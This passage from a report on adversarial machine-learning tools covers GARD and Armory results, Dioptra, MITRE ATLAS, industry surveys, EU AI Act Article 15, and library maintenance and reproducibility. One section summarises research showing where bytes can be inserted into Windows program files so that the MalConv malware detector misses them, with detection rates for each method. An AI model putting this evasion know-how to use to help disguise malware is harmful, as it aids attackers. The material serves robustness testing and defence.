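| Speech recognition, PGD | Word error rate (lower is better) | 0.10, 0.46 | 0.13, 0.53 | 100 |
| Several objects, Robust DPatch | Tracking score (higher is better) | 0.55, 0.48 | 0.42, 0.34 | 20 |
| One object, adversarial patch | Overlap with the true position (higher is better) | 0.55, 0.14 | 0.57, 0.19 | 20 |

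In the first two rows, the defence made the results worse with and without an attack. The defended tracker scored lower on clean video (0.42) than the undefended one did under attack (0.48). In the third row, the defence helped only slightly. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, a PGD patch attack on an object detector reached its goal in 99% of 100 cases with or without the defence.

These were simple baselines and the tests were small, so the results don't show how well GARD's best defences worked. A DARPA official told DefenseScoop (2024) that the programme had built state-of-the-art defences against physical attacks and added noise, and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

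DARPA (2021) also describes a pattern across the field in which defences that developers expect to stop many kinds of attack fail when the attack changes slightly. Google contributed a training course on this problem to GARD. The course contains "test dummies", deliberately broken defences that each represent a common idea, so that researchers can practise finding the fault.

GARD has ended, and its original Armory repository was archived as read-only in 2024. The successor is a Python library that runs a model on clean data, then on attacked data, then on attacked data with a defence. According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* page, which includes a copy of the README, the library covers only evasion and had 61 downloads in a month. It requires exactly version 1.15.1 of ART, so its users don't automatically get fixes from later versions.

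### Dioptra and MITRE ATLAS

NIST released its own test bed, Dioptra, to the public in July 2024. A user assembles a test from steps such as loading a dataset, running an attack and applying a defence. Dioptra runs the steps and records the settings and results so that others can repeat the test. The attacks are plug-ins, and NIST's examples use attacks from ART. Like Armory, Dioptra adds organisation and records to existing attacks. NIST offers it for other people's tests and doesn't use it to rank models or defences.

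MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue and contains no attack code. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used list of methods used by computer intruders. ATLAS contains tactics, techniques and case studies drawn from real incidents, red-team demonstrations and academic research (MITRE, 2023). Most of what the attack libraries do falls under one technique, crafting adversarial data, whose variants include white-box optimisation, black-box optimisation, transfer from a substitute model and manual modification. Other entries cover the surrounding steps, such as finding out which model a company uses and getting access to it.

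In March 2023, MITRE and Microsoft released Arsenal, a plug-in that connects Counterfit to CALDERA, MITRE's program for automatically imitating intruders. Arsenal's documentation describes an exercise environment with model servers and data stores to attack. The simulated intruder can begin by scanning for remote services and attack the model later. MITRE argued that most other tools are better suited to studying weaknesses inside a model than to studying the threats it faces as part of a company network. Arsenal launched with a limited number of attacker profiles, all based on public information.

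### A file that must still run

Malware detection is a good test of whether attacks from image research carry over to security, because an altered program must still run. A program file is a series of bytes with values from 0 to 255, but the values are codes, so a small numerical change can have a large effect. On ordinary PC processors, for instance, byte 116 can mean "jump if equal" and byte 117 "jump if not equal". An ℓ∞ budget, which limits how far each value can change, therefore does not ensure that the program still works.

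*secml-malware* (Demetrio and Biggio, 2021) describes a Python library that changes only bytes the program doesn't depend on. Windows program files still begin with a header for DOS, the operating system that preceded Windows, and Windows ignores most of it. One field in this header gives the position of the real header, so an attacker can insert bytes before the real header and correct that field. Similar fields give the positions of the program's sections, so the same method works before the first section. Windows also ignores bytes added at the end of the file.

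Demetrio and Biggio tested these changes on MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. It detected all the malware before the attacks. The table gives its detection rate afterwards, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Where the new bytes go | White-box, 50 steps | Black-box, 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial DOS | Unused part of the DOS header | 28% | 42% |
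| Extend | Space inserted before the real header | 5% | 10% |
| Shift | Space inserted before the first section | 80% | 65% |
| Padding | End of the file | 45% | 100% |
| GAMMA-padding | End of the file, copied from harmless programs | | 12% |

The location of the changes matters a great deal. Extend reached 5% after one step, while Shift barely worked with gradients. The attacks in the last two rows both add bytes at the end of the file and use only queries, but searching for individual bytes achieved nothing, while copying material from harmless programs cut detection to 14% within ten queries. Copying also did much better than padding with gradients. The comparison isn't exact, because the amounts of added material may differ, but it suggests that an attacker who knows what harmless files look like doesn't need gradients.

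The experiment used MalConv, a 2018 research model that Demetrio and Biggio chose for simplicity, and they don't report how many files they tested. They argue from the file format that the altered programs still work, but don't describe running them. A commercial product may also monitor what a program does once it starts, which none of these changes would hide. The library's attacks were supposed to become part of Counterfit, and Microsoft announced support for Windows programs in December 2021, but Counterfit's README lists attacks only for text, images and tables.

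### How many companies test for adversarial inputs

*Adversarial Machine Learning — Industry Perspectives*, published in 2020 by Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft, reports that 25 of the 28 organisations interviewed said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample included large companies, small businesses, non-profits and governments. The organisations most often named poisoning of the training data as the attack that would harm them most, ahead of adversarial examples.

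When Microsoft released Counterfit, it cited the finding that 25 of 28 organisations interviewed said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The figure has circulated widely since, but it doesn't give a rate for companies in general, because the sample was small and not random. It also doesn't measure how many companies test their systems, because a company without the right tools may still run some tests.

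Grosse and colleagues followed with a larger survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), which found some reports of real attacks on deployed models. Organisations that had faced threats or expected to be targeted had more defences in place. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2023), a later survey of 271 practitioners, compared the six most studied kinds of attack with how companies use AI. It found that all six could occur in practice, but that researchers often assumed the attacker had information that outsiders seldom have.

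GitHub activity can't fill the gap for more recent years. Owotogbe and colleagues warned in 2026 that stars and forks measure public interest and don't show private use inside companies. In 2021, Microsoft described Counterfit as heavily downloaded but gave no number.

### Whether real attackers need gradients

In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tricks, so security staff have good reason to put other work first. The cropped and blurred phishing pages that NIST describes come from this paper. Attackers want results with the least effort, and using a stolen password or making a few manual edits may be easier than running an optimiser.

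Some of the organisations that built the tools partly agree. Microsoft wrote in 2021 that relying too heavily on academic adversarial machine learning oversimplifies the problem, since attackers can also target the data, the supply chain and the systems that manage a model. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) concedes that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. In slides for a new programme called SABER, DARPA (2025) states that nobody has demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings. SABER is meant to test whether such attacks work there, using red teams that combine them with physical attacks, hacking and electronic warfare.

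The software around a model can stop an attack that fools the model. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested two kinds of attack on three open-source driving programs in a simulator. Some attacks made a model give wrong steering or stopping commands, but in some of the programs an ordinary controller or a GPS-based rule overrode those commands, so testing the model alone would have overstated the danger.

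One good reply to the sceptics is that the phishing study examined only pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. That sample would have missed any optimised attack that produced a confident wrong answer, so the study can show that simple tricks are common but can't rule out sophisticated ones.

Denying attackers access to gradients also protects a model less than it might seem to. Square Attack and GAMMA-padding have each succeeded with only about ten queries. Anyone can compute gradients for a model whose weights are public, and many companies build on such models. Coding agents can now write some attacks for a few dollars each, so cost is less of an obstacle. A company can also use gradients to look for its own model's worst case, even if its attackers can't.

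The sceptics are right that a security team should look at simple edits, stolen credentials and the software around the model before it tries PGD. A low robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't by itself show that a deployed product is in danger. But their argument is a much weaker reason to skip gradient attacks when someone claims that a model is robust, because that claim covers every input within the budget, however an attacker might find it.

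### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph requires them to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The technical measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. The same list includes poisoning of data or of pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

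The Act treats adversarial examples as a matter of cybersecurity. Its separate paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as those arising from a system's interaction with people. A company must take measures that suit the risk, but Article 15 sets no minimum robust accuracy and does not specify an attack, norm, ε or library.

High-risk systems include those that companies use to select job applicants or decide who qualifies for credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 15 applies to the first group from 2 August 2026 and to the second from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A separate article, which has applied since August 2025, requires adversarial testing of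 the most capable general-purpose models. Here, adversarial testing means red teaming to find serious risks of any kind.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. A company that follows a harmonised standard, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. Under Article 15, the Commission must also encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, specifies formal methods, which prove properties of a neural network mathematically, as interval bounds do. It therefore gives little guidance on choosing an attack library.

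A rule that only required companies to run a particular attack would leave a large gap. A company that had to test with APGD, for instance, could choose between implementations that find very different amounts of error with their default settings. Cinà and colleagues, who connect their benchmark to Article 15, warn that a certificate may be invalid if the tools behind it are ineffective.

Owotogbe and colleagues propose a more detailed record, in which the inventory of an AI system's components lists any robustness tool used to produce evidence about the system, with the repository, the exact version or commit, the date, the framework and other dependencies, the settings, and whether anyone still maintained the tool at the time. An auditor could then rerun the test, or see that the attack had a known fault.

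## Which libraries are still maintained

A library is maintained if people still fix its bugs and update it to work with new versions of the software it depends on. An unmaintained library can still be popular, and it can still be usable, meaning it installs alongside the user's model and gives correct results. Some libraries are finished and need few further changes.

A library that no longer receives commits may be either finished or broken. AutoAttack's repository has had no commits since 2023, according to the repository study by Owotogbe and colleagues, but RobustBench still uses it. AutoAttack's attacks and settings should stay the same, because any change would make new scores incomparable with old ones. AdverTorch's last commit was in 2022, and users report that it no longer loads with newer versions of PyTorch.

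### Five active tools out of 28

Owotogbe and colleagues published their study in August 2026. Their GitHub searches returned 334 candidates. They rejected 317, including tutorials, code that only reproduces one paper, and software without an open-source licence, and added the remaining 17 to the original 11.

They then sorted the 28 tools by a simple rule. A repository was archived if its owner had made it read-only on GitHub. Otherwise it was active if its default branch, the main line of development, had at least one commit in the 180 days before 21 January 2026, which means since 25 July 2025. By this rule, five tools were active, 22 were inactive and one, PromptBench, was archived. These are the active five:

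| Tool | First commit | Total commits | Contributors | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 2017 | 13,057 | 109 | Many kinds of model |
| SecML-Malware | 2019 | 217 | 6 | Windows malware detectors |
| SecML-Torch | 2023 | 503 | 10 | PyTorch models |
| LLMart | 2024 | 22 | 4 | Language models |
| ASTRA-RL | 2025 | 144 | 7 | Not a general image library |

Of the active libraries, only ART and SecML-Torch are general libraries like CleverHans and Foolbox. SecML-Torch implements three evasion attacks itself (PGD, FMN and DDN) and gets the others from Foolbox and Adversarial Library. Foolbox is inactive, so SecML-Torch users may be running code that nobody has changed since 2024.

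### How long development lasts

Owotogbe and colleagues also estimated how long a tool stays active. They couldn't just average the lifespans, because nobody knows when the five active tools will stop. They used the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study:

> S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) over all ages tᵢ up to t

S(t) is the estimated share of tools still active at age t. At each age tᵢ when some tools stop, dᵢ is the number that stop and nᵢ is the number still active and under observation just before.

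Suppose three tools stop being maintained at ages 1, 2 and 4, and two others are still active at ages 3 and 6. The estimated share still maintained is 4/5, or 80%, after one year and 80% × 3/4 = 60% after two. The tool that is now three years old then leaves the calculation, because it hasn't reached a greater age. At age 4, one of the two remaining tools stops, which leaves 60% × 1/2 = 30%. The median lifetime is therefore four years, whereas averaging only the three tools that stopped would give 2.3.

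For the 27 tools that weren't archived, the median was 40.63 months, or about 3.4 years. An estimated 92% were still active after one year and 30% after five. CleverHans, Foolbox, TextAttack and DeepRobust were all active for more than five years before becoming inactive, which helps explain why the five-year estimate is higher than the share of tools active in January 2026.

The paper also gives a second set of estimates, with a median of 2.89 years and 25.5% of tools active after five years. The two medians differ by almost exactly 180 days, probably because one calculation ends a tool's life at its last commit and the other ends it 180 days later, as the paper's stated method requires. On either estimate, a typical tool becomes inactive within about three and a half years. The percentages are uncertain, especially for older ages, because the sample has only 27 tools.

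### What the commit rule misses

A single commit is enough for a tool to count as active, even if it only corrects a spelling mistake. The lifespan estimates use only the dates of the first and last commits, so they ignore any gaps in between. Counterfit has only 64 commits, but one was in 2025, so its measured lifespan is about four years.

The 180-day cutoff also affects the count. Eleven of the 28 tools had a commit in 2025, so a one-year cutoff could have more than doubled the number of active tools. But 12 of the 22 inactive tools had no commits after 2023 and would be inactive even under a two-year cutoff. The finding that many of these tools have stopped changing is therefore more reliable than the exact count of five active tools.

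Owotogbe and colleagues compared the active and inactive tools on 12 measures, such as commits, contributors and closed issues. Six differences remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. This is weak evidence about what keeps a project going, because the active group has only five members and the rule for classifying tools as active already selects for recent commits. Active projects also aren't necessarily more responsive. ART took an average of 173 days to close an issue, compared with 80 for CleverHans.

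Stars are a poor measure of use because people rarely remove them when they stop using a tool. ART gained 837 stars in 2025, close to the most it has gained in a year, although its closed pull requests had fallen from 296 in 2021 to 60 in 2024. Downloads are a somewhat better measure. Pepy.tech counted 27,716 downloads of ART in 30 days, but that includes downloads by automated systems that reinstall the package each time they run a test.

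The GitHub repository search covered only Python projects and kept the ten with the most stars for each search term. Most attack libraries use Python, so the language restriction probably excluded few of them. Ranking by stars is a bigger problem because it favours older, better-known projects. Adversarial Library, which had some of the strongest implementations in AttackBench, is missing from the study.

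### Is it a fault for CleverHans to be inactive?

CleverHans had the most stars of the 28 tools, about 6,400, but no recent commits. Its current release, 4.0.0, dates from 24 July 2021, according to the package-checking service Snyk. In August 2025, the project scored zero out of ten for maintenance in an automated security check reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, because it had no commits or issue activity in 90 days. CleverHans still gained 221 stars in 2025, more than three times as many as SecML-Torch.

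There are good reasons to leave a reference implementation unchanged. The formula for FGSM hasn't changed since 2014, and a researcher who wants to repeat a result from 2021 needs the code from that year. If the maintainers kept improving an attack, each release could give a different robust accuracy for the same model.

This argument works only if the code is correct and still runs. In CleverHans 4.0.0, PGD returns the last image even when only an earlier one fooled the model. A maintained reference library would fix this in a new release and keep the old one available, which is the purpose of CleverHans's 2016 version-numbering rule. The problem is therefore the known error left in the current release, not inactivity alone. The library is still useful for reading and for repeating old experiments, but it is a poor choice as the only source of attacks in a new one.

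### How framework changes break a library

An attack library can stop working even if nobody changes its code. AdverTorch used a PyTorch function, `zero_gradients`, to clear the stored gradient between the steps of an attack. PyTorch's developers removed the function while reorganising their code, according to a reply in the forum thread *From torch.autograd.gradcheck import zero_gradients* to a user who had upgraded from version 1.8 to 1.9.

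A user reported the resulting error to AdverTorch on 5 December 2021, and another reported a related one in April 2024. Both reports are still open in the available copy of Borealis AI's *Issues* page. The repair is short, because a user can put the function back before importing the library:

```python
import sys, torch

def zero_gradients(x):
    if x.grad is not None:
        x.grad.detach_()
        x.grad.zero_()

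sys.modules["torch.autograd.gradcheck"].zero_gradients = zero_gradients
import advertorch
```

This version handles a single tensor and fixes only the missing function. Other changes to PyTorch may have caused further problems, so the user should still test the attack on a model with a known result.

ART's developers have dealt with similar changes as they arose. Without such fixes, a library eventually can't be installed. NewReleases' *ART 1.19.0*, a copy of the release notes, lists a fix to a call that used a deprecated function, one that its developers plan to remove. For version 1.17.1, Trusted-AI lists only one change, which removed an upper limit on the scikit-learn version. That limit had made ART hard to install alongside other packages.

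Sometimes the maintainers drop a framework instead. Version 1.20.0 of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) removed support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, along with any attacks that existed only for those frameworks, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. Someone with an old MXNet model therefore needs ART 1.19.2 or earlier, although the ART documentation still listed MXNet in June 2026.

Recent versions of PyTorch no longer support Python 3.8, the version Microsoft specifies for Counterfit. A team with a new model may therefore have to run Counterfit and the model in separate environments and send the inputs between them.

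An attack that does nothing but runs without an error message is more dangerous than one that fails to import, because the model then looks robust. The open Torchattacks bug reports listed on Ecosyste.ms include one that the FAB attack doesn't work and another that the one-pixel attack doesn't seem to work. Torchattacks has had no commits since 2023, so users have little reason to expect fixes.

### Latest releases and commits

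The table gives the latest release and last commit found for each library. Commit years come from the January 2026 study unless the table gives a full date or a 2026 date. Blank cells mean no release number was available.

| Library | Latest release | Last commit | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 1.20.1, 7 July 2025 | 13 November 2025, as of May 2026 | Active |
| SecML-Torch | 1.4, by April 2026 | 2026 | Active |
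| SecML-Malware | 0.4 | 2025 | Active |
| LLMart | 2025.06 | 2025 | Active |
| TextAttack | 0.3.10 | 2025 | Inactive |
| DeepRobust | | 2025 | Inactive |
| Counterfit | 1.1.0 | 2025 | Inactive |
| Foolbox | 3.3.4, 4 March 2024 | 2024 | Inactive |
| CleverHans | 4.0.0, 24 July 2021 | 2023 | Inactive |
| Torchattacks | 3.5.1 | 2023 | Inactive |
| AdverTorch | 0.2 | 2022 | Inactive |
| AdvBox | | 2022 | Inactive |

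SecML-Torch is the only library in the table with a known release in 2026. The date for Foolbox comes from DepScope, a package database. Foolbox's newest version on PyPI, Python's package index, was still 3.3.4 on 1 December 2026. ART's newest version was still 1.20.1 in June 2026, and Microsoft's page for Counterfit still showed version 1.1.0 in 2026.

ART's status is harder to judge than the label "dying" suggests. Beam, a website that tracks software projects, gives it that label. As of 23 May, beam's *Is Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox still actively maintained?* (2026) listed the last commit as 13 November 2025, so ART no longer met the 180-day rule that had made it active in January. The listing *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* gives a later date, 12 December 2025, probably because it counts changes outside the main branch.

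The Linux Foundation's LFX Insights page still listed ART as "Active" in October 2026, but gave it a health score of 43 out of 65, with the pace of development as its main weakness. Both labels seem too strong. ART has three maintainers who can merge changes and far more users than most of its rivals, but its development has clearly slowed.

Security faults are a practical test of whether a library is still maintained. On 12 May 2026, Red Hat, a software company that tracks such faults, recorded three in ART. One of them, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail*, affects versions up to 1.20.1. It is in ART's component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs on clusters. The component loads model files without a safety setting, so a malicious model from a stranger can run code on the tester's machine.

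A second fault, described in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31228 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026), also concerns the Kubeflow component. The third, described in *CVE-2026-31230 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026), lets an attacker run code through command-line arguments. Red Hat's records, including *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026), listed no corrected version for any of the three when last updated in June and July. People who only call ART's attacks from their own Python code probably don't use the Kubeflow component, but opening untrusted model files is still risky for them.

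### What to record so that others can repeat a result

People keep using old versions long after a fault is fixed. Before version 1.19.2, ART's wrapper for PyTorch object detectors changed some of the model's internal values whenever it computed a loss, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.19.2*. The gradients were inaccurate, and the model gradually changed during the attack. Version 1.19.1, which has this fault, was still ART's second most downloaded version in pepy.tech's quarterly figures, with about 5,600 downloads. Readers can't tell whether the fault affected a result if the report names ART without further detail.

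| What to record | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Library version and commit | Foolbox 3.3.4 from PyPI, or the full commit identifier | Corrections can change results |
| Framework and other packages | Exact versions of PyTorch, Python and NumPy | An update can stop the attack from running |
| Attack settings, including defaults | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255, 40 steps of ε/30, one random start | Defaults differ between libraries |
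| Random seed | 0, for both PyTorch and NumPy | PGD starts from a random point |
| Model and inputs | A checksum of the weights, the image numbers and any preprocessing | The same attack on other images gives another score |

A version number alone may not identify the code. CleverHans had commits after its 2021 release, so someone who installs version 4.0.0 from PyPI can get different code from someone who downloads the repository. A commit identifier specifies the exact code and stays the same if the repository moves to another account. The AdverTorch README, for example, lists the exact CleverHans commit its developers checked their attacks against, along with Foolbox 1.3.2, Keras 2.2.2 and TensorFlow 1.11.0.

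The seed fixes the random choices, such as PGD's starting points, but doesn't guarantee identical results. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which slightly changes the rounding. According to Foolbox's notes for version 1.4.0, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, this can change a model's answer very close to a decision boundary. Minimum-norm attacks are designed to end there, so testers should run them with several seeds and report the spread as well as the individual results.

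They should also save the environment, for example as a container, which packages the software with everything it needs to run. The adversarial examples are worth saving too, because anyone with the model can then check that the perturbations stay within the budget and that the model mislabels the images, without installing an attack library that may no longer run. The files should keep the full floating-point values, because saving the images as JPEGs or rounding them to whole colour values can undo a small perturbation.
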